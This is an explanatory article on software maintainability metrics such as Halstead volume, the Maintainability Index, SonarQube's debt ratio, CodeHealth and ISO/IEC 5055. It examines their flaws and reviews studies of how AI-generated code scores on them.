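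### Halstead volume

In the 1970s the computer scientist Maurice Halstead proposed measuring a program by its vocabulary. Operators are symbols such as `%` and `==`, and operands are the names and values they act on. If N is the total number of operators and operands and η is the number of distinct ones, the volume is

V = N log₂ η

The condition in `by_four`, `year % 4 == 0`, has two operators and three operands, all different. Its volume is 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6. The condition in `full_rule` has 17 symbols, 10 of them distinct, and a volume of 17 × log₂ 10, or about 56.5. (Tools have to decide whether things like `return` and brackets count, so they may give other values.)

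Halstead derived further quantities from the same counts. Difficulty is half the number of distinct operators times the average number of uses of each operand. Effort is difficulty times volume, and dividing effort by 18 is supposed to give the programming time in seconds, which is about 14 for the `full_rule` condition. Dividing volume by 3,000 is supposed to estimate the number of bugs. The estimate is 0.019 for `full_rule` and 0.004 for `by_four`, although only `by_four` has a bug.

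Halstead volume depends on how many symbols a program has and how many of them are distinct. It doesn't depend on their order or on whether names are informative, so `year` and `q` each count as one operand.

### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index combines volume, complexity and length in a single score. Radon's documentation lists the following version as the original one:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

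V is the Halstead volume, G the cyclomatic complexity, L the number of source lines, and ln the natural logarithm. Higher scores are meant to indicate code that is easier to maintain. According to Welker's *The Software Maintainability Index Revisited* (2001), Oman and Hagemeister's first version, from 1991, used Halstead's effort instead of volume, with a weight of 3.42. It also included an optional term of 0.99 times the average number of comment lines per module. Others later switched to volume, which some academics trusted more, and limited the influence of comments because the index had often been too sensitive to them.

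Radon uses the later comment term and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100:

MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171)

C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians as if it were an angle in degrees. Take a program with V = 500, G = 8 and L = 30. The first three deductions are 32.32, 1.84 and 55.10, which leaves 81.74 of the 171 points. Without comments the score is therefore 100 × 81.74 / 171, or about 48. Here is the same program with comments added:

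| Share of comment lines | Comment term | MI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 |
| 5% | 22.1 | 61 |
| 25% | 42.7 | 73 |

The program behaves identically in all three rows. The formula would give the same score whether the comments explained the code well, were out of date, or had nothing to do with it. Going from no comments to 5% raises the score as much as removing 96 branches, since each branch lowers it by only 0.23 points. According to Radon's *Command-line Usage*, multi-line strings also count as comments by default. Python programmers usually write their documentation in such strings, but a program can also use them for ordinary text.

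These scores already affect how models are trained. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write tests and gave larger rewards for passing tests of difficult programs. Part of their difficulty estimate is 1 − MI/100. If MI is calculated with Radon's formula, adding comments alone would lower that part from 0.52 to 0.27 for the example program.

Differences in the formula also make scores from different tools hard to compare. If a tool skipped the conversion to radians, 5% comments would lower the example's score to 39 and 25% would raise it to 77, because the sine rises and falls as its input grows. Radon's documentation lists another variant with base-2 logarithms, under which the 81.74 points would be 43. Its introduction defines L as source lines, but its guide for programmers lists logical lines among the inputs. A study that reports an index should therefore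 name the tool and version. According to Radon's introduction, the index is still very experimental and deserves less weight than the tool's other metrics.

Welker, who had used the maintainability index for about eight years and still recommended it, illustrates its limits by comparing two programs that print the words of "The Twelve Days of Christmas". The first did better on length, cyclomatic complexity and the index without comments, but its output contained a spelling mistake. He leaves readers to decide which program they would want to maintain. He advises using the index to choose which code people should examine, and checking the comments by hand if they change the unscaled score by more than 15 points. In Radon's calculation, comments exceed that limit when they make up just over 2% of lines.

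### Duplication, coupling and cohesion

If a program contains the same code in five places, a maintainer who fixes a bug in one has to find the other four. SonarQube reports the number of lines in duplicated blocks as a percentage of all lines. If a 20-line block appears twice in a 400-line program, the figure is 40/400, or 10%.

For most languages, Sonar counts code as duplicated only if at least 100 identical tokens in a row are spread over at least 10 lines. For Java, it requires 10 identical statements. A five-line Python function pasted into 40 files adds nothing to the score. Sonar ignores differences in indentation and quoted text when it compares code. It does not count two functions that do the same job in different ways, even though a maintainer has to keep them consistent.

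Coupling is how much the parts of a program depend on one another, and cohesion is how well the contents of one part belong together. Chidamber and Kemerer (1994) proposed widely used measures of both for programs built from classes, which group data with the functions (called methods) that work on it. Their measure of coupling is the number of other classes to which a class is connected, because one uses the other's methods or data. For cohesion they count pairs of methods:

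LCOM = max(0, P − Q)

Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) is the number of pairs of methods in a class that share none of the class's data, minus the number that share some, with negative results set to 0. A higher value is worse. For example, an `Invoice` class might have `add_item` and `total`, which both use the list of items, and `send`, which uses only an email address. Two pairs share no data and one does, so LCOM is 1. Moving `send` to another class would reduce it to 0.

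Such counts include only connections that are visible in the code. For instance, the brittle `price` function depended on the program that wrote the order file, even if neither program's code referred to the other.

### SonarQube's issues and CodeScene's CodeHealth

Other tools look for specific faults. SonarQube checks code against a set of rules and reports an issue wherever the code matches one. Each rule describes a pattern, such as an unused variable or an overly long function. SonarQube counts issues separately for maintainability, reliability and security. Pylint, an analyser for Python, sorts its findings into conventions (style), refactoring suggestions, warnings and errors.

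SonarQube also converts the maintainability issues into time. Every rule comes with an estimate of the minutes needed to fix a violation, and the sum of these is the technical debt. The ratio is

technical-debt ratio = technical debt / (cost per line × lines of code)

with a default cost of 30 minutes per line. Sonar's own example has 122,563 minutes of debt in 63,987 lines. Developing those lines would have cost 1,919,610 minutes, so the ratio is 6.4%. A ratio of up to 5% earns an A, and the grades then go down to E at 50% or more, so this project gets a B.

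Both the repair time and the development time in this ratio are assumed. The repair times come from the rules, not from measurements in the project being assessed. At the default of 30 minutes per line, the million lines of the Bun rewrite would take 500,000 hours, or around 250 years of work for one person. Sumner thought three engineers could have done it in a year, which is about 22 seconds per line. Translating existing code is unusually quick, but the default is clearly a poor guide to the effort of producing code with a model. Users can change the setting. Qlty, another analysis tool, reports a ratio with the same name but estimates development effort differently, so its percentages aren't comparable with Sonar's.

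SonarQube bases its reliability rating on the most severe issue it finds. A single issue in the most severe class, "blocker", gives a program an E regardless of its length.

CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 (best) in the commercial tool CodeScene. According to Borg and colleagues, it combines more than 25 code smells known to make programs harder for people to understand. Borg works for CodeScene, and CodeHealth did better than SonarQube's debt figure and the Maintainability Index in the group's own comparisons. The smells were chosen for their effect on human readers, so it is an open question how far the score applies to an agent that maintains the code. As with any single score, files with the same result might also have different problems. For example, one file that scores 6 might have deep nesting and another might have copied code.

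### ISO/IEC 5055

ISO/IEC 5055, published in March 2021, is an international standard for counting faults in source code. *Measuring the Structural Quality of Software Systems* (Curtis, Martin and Douziech, 2022) credits its initial development to the Consortium for Information and Software Quality (CISQ), with contributions from experts at 31 companies. The standard measures code directly, which addresses an earlier objection from Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) that the metrics then proposed for maintainability mostly measured how well technical staff carried out maintenance and were not based on the source code.

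The standard lists weaknesses, which CISQ defines as violations of rules of good architectural and coding practice. It uses the terms of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The weaknesses fall under four of the characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010, which CISQ's *Standards to Automate Software Measurement* summarises as follows:

- **Reliability:** weaknesses that affect whether the software stays available, tolerates faults and recovers from them.
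- **Security:** the weaknesses that attackers exploit most.
- **Performance efficiency:** weaknesses that affect response time and the use of processor, memory and other resources.
- **Maintainability:** weaknesses that make the software harder to understand, change, test or scale.

Under maintainability, Perforce's *ISO 5055 Overview* mentions methods with too many parameters, hard-coded values, oversized components, duplicated code and tightly coupled modules. Several of the earlier metrics therefore reappear as yes-or-no checks.

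The basic measure for each characteristic is the number of weaknesses found, and dividing it by the size of the program gives a density. CISQ explains that the same weakness can take several forms, so the standard represents each one as one or more detection patterns to help toolmakers automate the count. A program with a count of zero has none of the listed weaknesses in the forms the tool can detect, but it could still behave incorrectly, for example by charging every customer twice.

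### False alarms and missed defects

All of these counts depend on how well the tool recognises a problem. Consider an extended version of the delivery-fee function:

```python
def amount_due(total, country):
    if country == "Norway":
        fee = 12
    if country != "Norway":
        fee = 20
    return total + fee
```

One of the two conditions always holds, so `fee` always has a value. However, a simple analyser treats the conditions as unrelated. It therefore checks a path on which both are false and reports a false positive, warning that `fee` may have no value.

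A better analyser could handle this case, but mathematicians have proved that no tool can correctly answer questions like "does this program ever use a variable that has no value?" for every program. Toolmakers therefore have to approximate. A tool that warns whenever it can't rule out a problem produces false alarms, while one that warns only when a problem is nearly certain misses real defects (false negatives).

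Suppose a program has 20 defects of some kind, and a tool gives 50 warnings, 15 of which are correct. Its precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is 30%. Its recall, the share of defects it finds, is 75%. A stricter setting might leave 12 warnings, 10 of them correct, which would raise precision to 83% and lower recall to 50%. Which setting is better depends on who uses the tool. A team that gets 35 false alarms may stop reading the warnings, but the developers of a medical device may prefer the false alarms to missing five more defects.

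Tools miss defects for other reasons too. The tool may have no check for the defect, as with the missing century rule. The code may contain a known weakness in a form that none of the tool's patterns cover. Or the relevant information may be in another file. If a function returns nothing for an unknown customer, and code in another file tries to read that customer's name, a tool that checks one file at a time cannot connect the two.

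SonarQube's false positive count is the number of issues that somebody has marked as false positives, and it is zero if nobody reviews the issues. Different tools usually find different numbers of issues in the same program, so a comparison between two models' code needs the same tool, version and rules for both.

A warning can also be right but unimportant. Pylint warns when a file has no documentation string at the top, which is useful for a shared library but hardly for a ten-line answer to an exercise.

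### Why counts need dividing by length

Longer programs give a tool more chances to find something. If one model writes 20 lines with 4 findings and another writes 100 lines with 10, the second has more findings but far fewer per line. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a study of Python code from 73 models, therefore calculate a density:

density = 100 × (total findings in a group of programs) / (total source lines in the group)

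The two programs above have densities of 20 and 10 findings per 100 lines. Because the formula divides total findings by total lines, long programs affect the result more than short ones. Together, the two programs have 14 findings in 120 lines, or 11.7 per 100, whereas the average of their separate densities is 15.

A weakness of dividing by length is that padding lowers the density. If a model spreads the first program over 40 lines and the 4 findings remain, its density falls from 20 to 10, even though a maintainer has twice as much to read. SonarQube's debt ratio has the same weakness. Reporting both figures, as Huang and colleagues do, is best because the raw count shows how much there is to fix and the density shows how concentrated the findings are.

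They also warn that a program can be short and simple because it is unfinished. If a model stops halfway through a hard task, its code may lack the most complicated branches and get excellent scores, so they analyse separately the programs that pass their tests. This excludes many unfinished programs, but some may remain because incorrect code can pass tests.

### Where thresholds come from

A score of 12 or 48 means little without a threshold for what is acceptable. The best-known threshold is McCabe's limit of 10 for cyclomatic complexity, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". He based it on his experience with Fortran programmers, some of whom consistently wrote code with a complexity between 3 and 7, while others often reached 40 or 50. His only supporting evidence was that, for 24 subroutines from a graphics system, ranking by complexity closely matched the project members'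 ranking by reliability. The sample was small and included only subroutines already known to be troublesome. McCabe also allowed an exception to the limit for long lists of separate cases.

Radon keeps 10 as a boundary. It gives an A to functions that score up to 5, a B up to 10, and so on to an F above 40. Its thresholds for the Maintainability Index are very lenient, with an A for 20 or more, a B for 10 to 19 and a C below that. The example program gets an A in all three versions. Even a program with V = 5,000, G = 40 and L = 250 scores 16, a B, and 5% of comment lines would raise that to 29, an A. Short answers to benchmark tasks will therefore nearly always get an A, which makes the letter useless for comparing models. Welker noticed that object-oriented programs also score well because they tend to have many small modules, and suggested raising the thresholds for them.

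Other thresholds come from comparing companies. Borg and colleagues propose setting CodeHealth targets against data from CodeScene's customers, with the 90th percentile marking the leaders and the 10th the laggards. A company can then compare itself with similar companies, but the threshold would drop if everyone's code got worse. Software buyers can also write a threshold into a contract, and CISQ reports that some use structural measures this way, as a condition for accepting delivered software.

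| Measure | Input | Quality it is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines or statements | Size, and the effort of reading |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Decisions | Testability |
| Cognitive complexity | Breaks in the flow, weighted by nesting | Ease of understanding |
| Halstead volume | Operators and operands | Amount of information to take in |
| Maintainability Index | Volume, complexity, lines, sometimes comments | Overall maintainability |
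| Duplicated lines | Repeated blocks of code | Ease of making consistent changes |
| Coupling | Connections between classes | Modularity |
| LCOM | Data shared between methods | Cohesion |
| SonarQube debt ratio | Estimated repair time, lines of code | Maintainability relative to size |
| CodeHealth | More than 25 code smells | Ease of understanding and change |
| ISO/IEC 5055 | Listed weaknesses | Reliability, security, performance efficiency, maintainability |

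## How does AI-generated code score on these metrics?

Researchers have run these tools on models' answers to programming exercises, AI-written code in public repositories, and whole applications. In one comparison, a model's code had far fewer bugs than human code, while in another, AI-written files had twice as many high-severity security alerts per line. The studies measured different kinds of code and used different baselines, so these apparently contradictory results can only be interpreted alongside the study designs.

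### 73 models on the same exercises

Huang and colleagues took their programs from LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of short competition-style problems that its makers sort into easy, medium and hard. The benchmark holds ten answers per model for each of up to 1,055 problems. They kept each model's first answer to each problem, which gave them 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. They ran Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on all of them, then repeated the analysis on only those that passed the benchmark's tests.

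The models differ most on maintainability and structure (style findings, length, comments and complexity) and less on reliability. SonarQube found almost no security issues, but this is weak evidence that the code is secure, because contest problems rarely involve files, passwords or databases.

The detailed results cover ten models, the most accurate from each organisation, and which ones appear to write untidy code depends on the tool. On correct solutions to hard problems, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averages 44 Pylint warnings per program, while DeepSeek-R1 averages 0.25 in programs of similar length. Their SonarQube results are much closer, at 2.19 and 1.85 maintainability issues per program. On easy problems, Mistral-Large has one of the lowest densities of Pylint findings but the highest density of SonarQube maintainability issues, at 9.1 per 100 lines compared with 4.4 to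 5.6 for the other nine models.

Across all 73 models, programs that pass the tests are longer on average than programs that fail, and have slightly more comments. They also have a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues. Huang and colleagues suggest that some failed programs are short because the model left them unfinished.

This can't be the main explanation for the ten leading models. For eight of them, the average solution to a hard problem gets shorter when you leave out failed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average, for example, falls from 46 lines to 39. The hard problems these models fail probably also need the most code. The overall pattern may therefore come partly from mixing strong models, which write long programs and usually pass, with weak models, which write short programs and usually fail.

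Huang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, an older set of short Python exercises. On HumanEval, the more accurate models were less likely to write much longer code, and their code tended to have fewer Pylint findings. The relationship between correctness and these scores evidently depends on the exercises.

### More findings but a lower density

Harder problems need longer programs, which raises the number of findings but not necessarily their density. Here are the averages for correct solutions by Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba:

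| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint findings per program | 5.19 | 13.87 |
| Source lines per program | 11.36 | 41.05 |
| Pylint findings per 100 source lines | 45.68 | 33.78 |

The programs became 3.6 times as long but had only 2.7 times as many findings, so the density of findings fell. It fell for all ten models.

A likely reason for the fall is that Pylint reports some things once per file, such as a missing documentation string at the top. If every Qwen program lacked that string, this finding alone would add 8.8 per 100 lines to the easy programs but only 2.4 to the hard ones, which would account for more than half of the fall. SonarQube's density of maintainability issues for the same programs rose slightly, from 5.55 to 5.80, so there is little reason to think that Qwen writes tidier code for harder problems.

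### How comments raise the Maintainability Index

OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 write very similar programs for easy problems, by most measures. These are their averages for correct solutions:

| | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 12.29 | 12.79 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 5.94 | 6.10 |
| All Pylint findings | 6.41 | 6.38 |
| Pylint errors | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Blank lines | 3.93 | 1.54 |
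| Comment lines | 3.59 | 0.02 |
| Maintainability Index | 82.1 | 64.9 |

The 17-point gap on the index is large for programs of almost the same size and complexity. Radon's formula doesn't count blank lines or Pylint errors, so comments are the main visible difference that could affect the index. Their effect is large enough to explain the whole gap, since a program with o3's averages has comments on about 18% of its lines, which adds about 22 points.

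The other models fit this explanation. The three models of the ten with the lowest index on easy problems are also the only three that write almost no comments (0.02 or 0.03 lines per program). Nobody checked whether o3's comments would help a reader. o3's code may still be better than DeepSeek-R1's, since it has fewer Pylint errors and SonarQube reliability issues, neither of which the index measures.

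### GPT-4o and human contest solutions

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compares code from GPT-4o with human code. It uses APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python problems with human solutions from sites such as Codeforces. GPT-4o solved the problems in three ways: from the description alone (zero-shot), from the description plus human solutions to the same problem (few-shot), and after further training on 240 solved problems (fine-tuned). The researchers then ran SonarQube on the human code and all three sets of model code.

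They concluded that the model's code had fewer bugs overall than human code. They estimated that the odds of a bug in the zero-shot code were less than 1% of the odds in human code at every level of difficulty. The zero-shot odds of a code smell were 3.57 times the human odds on introductory problems, but the differences on interview and competition problems weren't statistically significant.

The ratios exaggerate these contrasts. Molison and colleagues report each group's share of all the bugs or smells in the four groups, and their odds for code smells match what you get by treating those shares as probabilities. On introductory problems, zero-shot code had about 51% of the smells and human code about 22%, a ratio of 2.3 that the odds formula turns into roughly 3.6. The shares of bugs also imply small totals, about 427 in the human code and 20 in the zero-shot code. If the two groups contained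 similar numbers of programs, the contrast is still large, but closer to 20 to 1 than to several hundred to 1.

The same arithmetic weakens the finding that the fine-tuned model wrote the cleanest code. Molison and colleagues tested it on only 480 problems, so its share of the smells would be small whatever the quality of its code. On interview problems, its share of the bugs works out at 33, compared with 14 for the zero-shot code, which seems to have covered many more problems.

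The model's advantage shrank on harder problems. For introductory problems, SonarQube estimated that an issue would take 7.2 minutes to fix in the human code and 3.75 minutes in the zero-shot code. For competition problems, the estimates were 6.95 and 6.14 minutes, and those for the few-shot and fine-tuned code were higher than for the human code. SonarQube rated about 23% of the smells in the zero-shot competition programs as critical, compared with 12% in the human ones. But a critical issue can be less serious than it sounds. One in a human program was the line `from itertools import *`, which imports a library that the program never uses.

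Molison and colleagues also ran 15 programs from each group. All 15 human programs gave the right answers, compared with 8 zero-shot, 13 few-shot and 7 fine-tuned programs. The few-shot result is inflated because the prompts contained solutions. Some of the failing programs had hard-coded inputs, and others defined a function but never called it. The samples are tiny, but they show that code with fewer SonarQube bugs can be wrong more often.

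### AI-written files in public repositories

People write contest solutions to be correct and seldom expect anyone to maintain them, so code from real repositories is a more relevant comparison. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They discarded irrelevant matches using rules, a language model and some manual labelling, which left 19,816 files. For each one, they randomly picked two human-written files from the same repository, in the same language and of similar size where possible, for a total of 36,467.

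| | AI-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines per file | 171 | 132 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per function | 2.62 | 2.47 |
| Deepest nesting per function | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Duplicated lines | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| High-severity security alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Critical security alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.04 | 0.05 |
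| Files edited again within 90 days | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The difference in complexity is tiny, at 3% of a standard deviation. It is statistically significant, but with this many files almost any difference would be. The AI-written files are longer because they contain more code, not a higher proportion of comments, which make up 18% of both groups.

The doubling of high-severity alerts from CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding bugs and vulnerabilities, depends heavily on the language. In JavaScript the density was 4.02 in AI-written code and 1.14 in human code, but in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, it was 0.08 in AI-written code and 0.79 in human code. In Python and Java the human files had more alerts overall. A sample with less JavaScript could therefore have given a quite different average.

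Mao and colleagues interpret the later edits as a sign that AI-written code needs more maintenance, but the size of the original commits (saved sets of changes) may be a simpler explanation. The human files came from commits that touched 345 files on average, compared with 93 for the AI-written files. Commits that large often import or reorganise existing code, which people may then leave alone for months. In both groups, the large majority of files had no edits during the 90 days.

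### How many of the issues stay

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) instead followed individual issues over time. It covered 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories, each with at least 100 stars. Each commit record named one of five coding assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin) as an author or co-author. Liu and colleagues ran Pylint, ESLint (a similar tool for JavaScript) and the security scanner Semgrep on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files just before and just after each commit.

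About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, with rates from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. These commits introduced 484,366 issues, an average of 17.5 each. Code smells made up 89.3% of the issues, correctness issues 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. Most of the correctness issues were undefined names. For example, in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that used a variable, `cache`, that didn't exist at that point in the program. The maintainers fixed the error 42 days later.

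The assistants fixed slightly more existing code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The counting method slightly favours the assistants. Liu and colleagues counted a new issue only if it was on a line that the commit had changed, but counted an old issue as fixed whenever it disappeared, even if the commit had just deleted the function containing it.

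Of the 464,900 traceable issues, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present in the latest version of the repository. The share was about the same for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). Perhaps people either fix an issue within weeks or leave it, although the older and newer issues come from different projects and models. An issue counts as resolved if somebody later deleted or rewrote the whole file, which lowers the measured survival rate. In a manual check of 99 issues, about 86% were real and about 85% of the survival labels were right.

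It is hard to say whether 22.7% is high because Liu and colleagues have no human baseline. They couldn't be sure that any group of commits was free of unlabelled AI code. They cite earlier research in which smells in human code also survived for a long time.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Another way to get a baseline is to compare whole projects before and after they adopt an AI tool. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, makes this comparison for 807 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent.

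He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. Suppose that warnings rise from 100 to 150 in projects that adopt Cursor, and from 100 to 120 over the same months in similar projects without it. The estimated effect of Cursor is then 30 extra warnings, because the other 20 would probably have appeared anyway. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. A project that adopts Cursor just as it starts growing quickly would break that assumption.

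One study of AI tool adoption found that development sped up afterwards, but only temporarily. *Beyond Functional Correctness: Design Issues in AI IDE-Generated Large-Scale Projects* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study also found a lasting rise in complexity and static analysis warnings. Of the studies here, the adoption study comes closest to measuring how an AI tool affects a project over time.

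GitClear, which sells tools for analysing programmers' work, examined 211 million changed lines of code for its 2025 report. Copied lines grew from 8.3% of changes in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024, while moved lines, which GitClear takes as a sign of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), fell from about 25% to under 10%. The trend coincides with the spread of AI assistants, but GitClear did not separate AI-written lines from human ones, and it benefits if customers worry about code quality. The figures are a reason to look into duplication, but they are poor evidence that AI models caused the increase.

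### Ten applications built with Cursor

Kashif and colleagues had Cursor build ten applications from scratch, including an online shop, a social media app and a point-of-sale system. One of the researchers guided it feature by feature, tested the results and asked for corrections, but wrote no code. The applications average 16,965 lines. In the researchers' own tests, the applications met 91% of their requirements on average, although Cursor had drafted those requirements and a researcher had corrected them.

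CodeScene reported 1,305 design issues in the ten applications. The most common were duplicated code (383), complex methods (377) and overly long methods (171). In an app for learning Chinese vocabulary, Cursor wrote separate but nearly identical methods for easy, medium and hard quizzes. These methods and their helpers contain about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones.

SonarQube reported 4,805 issues, but Kashif and colleagues rejected 1,612 (33.5%) as false positives after checking them by hand. For example, SonarQube flagged underscores in class names in a WordPress plugin, although WordPress's documentation recommends them. CodeScene and SonarQube overlapped on only 133 issues.

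The ten applications had no human-written versions for comparison, so it's unclear whether a person building them at the same speed would have duplicated less code. The researchers mostly asked for working features in their prompts, and an instruction to look for repeated code after each feature might have removed much of the duplication.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Code measured | Evidence that AI wrote it | Compared with |
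|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Short Python exercises | Benchmark records | Other models |
| Molison and colleagues | Short Python exercises | The researchers generated it | Human solutions |
| Mao and colleagues | Files in public repositories | Comments in the files | Human files from the same repositories |
| Liu and colleagues | Commits in popular repositories | Commit records | The code before each commit |
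| He and colleagues | Whole repositories | Adoption of Cursor | Similar projects without Cursor |
| GitClear | Changed lines | None for individual lines | Earlier years |
| Kashif and colleagues | Ten new applications | The researchers generated it | Nothing |

**Task type** limits which faults can appear. A 12-line exercise is too short to contain three near-identical quiz generators, so you can learn almost nothing about duplication or coupling from benchmark results. Short programs can also look worse per line. The easy LiveCodeBench solutions have 4.4 to 9.1 SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 source lines, while the Cursor applications have about 2.8 issues of any kind per 100 lines, even with false positives included. This comparison is rough because the languages and line-counting methods differ, and the lower rate does not mean that the Cursor applications are easier to maintain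 than a 12-line function.

Differences in the human code used for comparison explain much of the apparent conflict over bugs. GPT-4o's code compared well with solutions to contest problems, written by people who had little reason to make them tidy. Mao and colleagues used files from projects that people share and maintain, and found a slightly higher overall density of alerts in the AI-written code. Some of their "human" files may also contain unlabelled AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

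**How a study detects AI authorship** affects what kind of AI use it covers. A comment such as "generated by ChatGPT" suggests that someone copied an answer from a chat window and chose to disclose it. Coding agents can leave their names in the commit record, and they usually have access to the rest of the project. The two repository studies therefore probably describe different ways of working. Neither covers people who use AI without leaving a trace.

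Length normalisation matters especially for complexity, because a project's total complexity rises whenever it gets more code, even if each new function is as simple as the old ones. A rise in complexity after a project adopts Cursor is therefore compatible with the nearly equal complexity per function that Mao and colleagues found. Similarly, among the five assistants, Claude introduced 1.95 issues per commit and Devin 0.89, but neither figure is adjusted for commit size. Liu and colleagues also warn that the differences may come from how people use the tools.

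The findings on duplication are harder to reconcile. Mao and colleagues found less of it in AI-written files, mainly because the human files shared more code with other files. They suggest that people reuse templates and utilities, while models write each file afresh. An AI-written file could still do the same job as an existing one with different code, which a duplication checker would miss. Their human sample was also nearly twice as large and often had two files from the same repository, which may have given the tool more chances to find matches. GitClear measured copying in new changes over several years, so both results could be correct.

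The **age of the models** limits all of these findings. Molison and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The ten models in the detailed LiveCodeBench results come from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Mao and colleagues' files date from 2025 at the latest and mostly mention ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues' commits run to early 2026, which makes theirs the most recent evidence from real projects, though it mixes several generations of each assistant. Scores such as DeepSeek-R1's missing comments or GPT-4o's extra smells on introductory problems come from models that few people would now choose for programming. METR's maintainers saw code quality improve between two Claude models released within months of each other, so current models may well score differently. Comments will still affect the Maintainability Index, and length will still affect density, in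 the same way for newer models, because these effects come from the formulas.

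## Does a good score mean the code is easy to change?

Comments were enough to explain a 17-point gap on the Maintainability Index between o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Such a gap matters to a maintainer only if the code with the higher score takes less work to change. To test this, researchers have to score code, have people or programs change it, and compare the scores with the time spent and the mistakes made. They were doing this with human-written code long before language models wrote code, and many of the metrics were poor predictors of either.

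### Do the metrics measure anything besides size?

Long files take longer to read and usually contain more bugs. They also have more decisions, symbols and connections to other files, so most metrics get worse as a file grows. Suppose one file has 1,000 lines, 200 decisions and 20 bugs, and another has 100 lines, 20 decisions and 2 bugs. Cyclomatic complexity, which is based on the number of decisions, predicts the bugs perfectly, but counting lines is easier and works just as well. To show that complexity predicts anything that length doesn't, you need to compare files of the same length with different complexity.

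Gil and Lalouche (2017) examined this problem for 26 metrics, including Chidamber and Kemerer's, in *On the Correlation between Size and Metric Validity*. The more closely a metric followed size, the better it predicted the external outcomes it was meant to predict. When they adjusted the metrics for size, the metrics lost most of their predictive power.

For *Questioning Software Maintenance Metrics* (2012), Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus hired six developers to carry out three maintenance tasks on four systems that did the same job, and measured their effort directly. The Maintainability Index, code smells and other structural measures disagreed about which systems were better, and only size and low cohesion were strongly associated with extra effort. Because the study compared only four systems, however, a moderately useful metric could easily have looked useless.

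A programmer can still use complexity scores to find the function in a long file that needs the most tests. The size problem matters more when comparing models that write very different amounts of code.

CodeHealth has the best results of any composite score. CodeScene's researchers found that files with low CodeHealth cost more to maintain, carry a higher risk of defects and slow down new team members. CodeHealth also outperformed SonarQube and the Maintainability Index in a comparison that used a public set of expert ratings.

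CodeScene sells CodeHealth, so it has a commercial interest in these results, as Sonar does in those for cognitive complexity. The findings may still be right, but independent replication would be valuable. Agreement with experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because experts and toolmakers may share ideas about what good code looks like. Long files tend to have both more smells and more defects, so a correlation between the two meets Gil and Lalouche's objection only if it holds among files of similar length.

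### People extending code that others wrote with AI

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI assistance is harder for the next person to change. They published their plan before collecting data. Of the 151 participants who completed the tasks, 95% were professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They submitted 39 valid solutions written with AI assistants and 37 written without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 new participants one of these solutions to extend without AI. Forty of them got AI-assisted code.

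| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Unaided code | Difference (95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) | Cliff's δ = −0.079 |
| Perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) | Cohen's d = −0.21 |
| CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) | Cohen's d = 0.28 |
| Test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 points) | Cliff's δ = 0.09 |

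None of the differences is statistically significant. Cohen's d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and values around 0.2 count as small. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random value from one group is higher than a random value from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. A delta of −0.079 means if you picked one person from each group, the one with AI-assisted code would be faster about 54% of the time.

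AI assistance may still make a difference that this experiment couldn't detect. The interval for time runs from an hour and a half saved to more than half an hour lost. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also noisy because almost half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to use people's own estimates of how long they had worked. The experiment makes a large harm unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate one.

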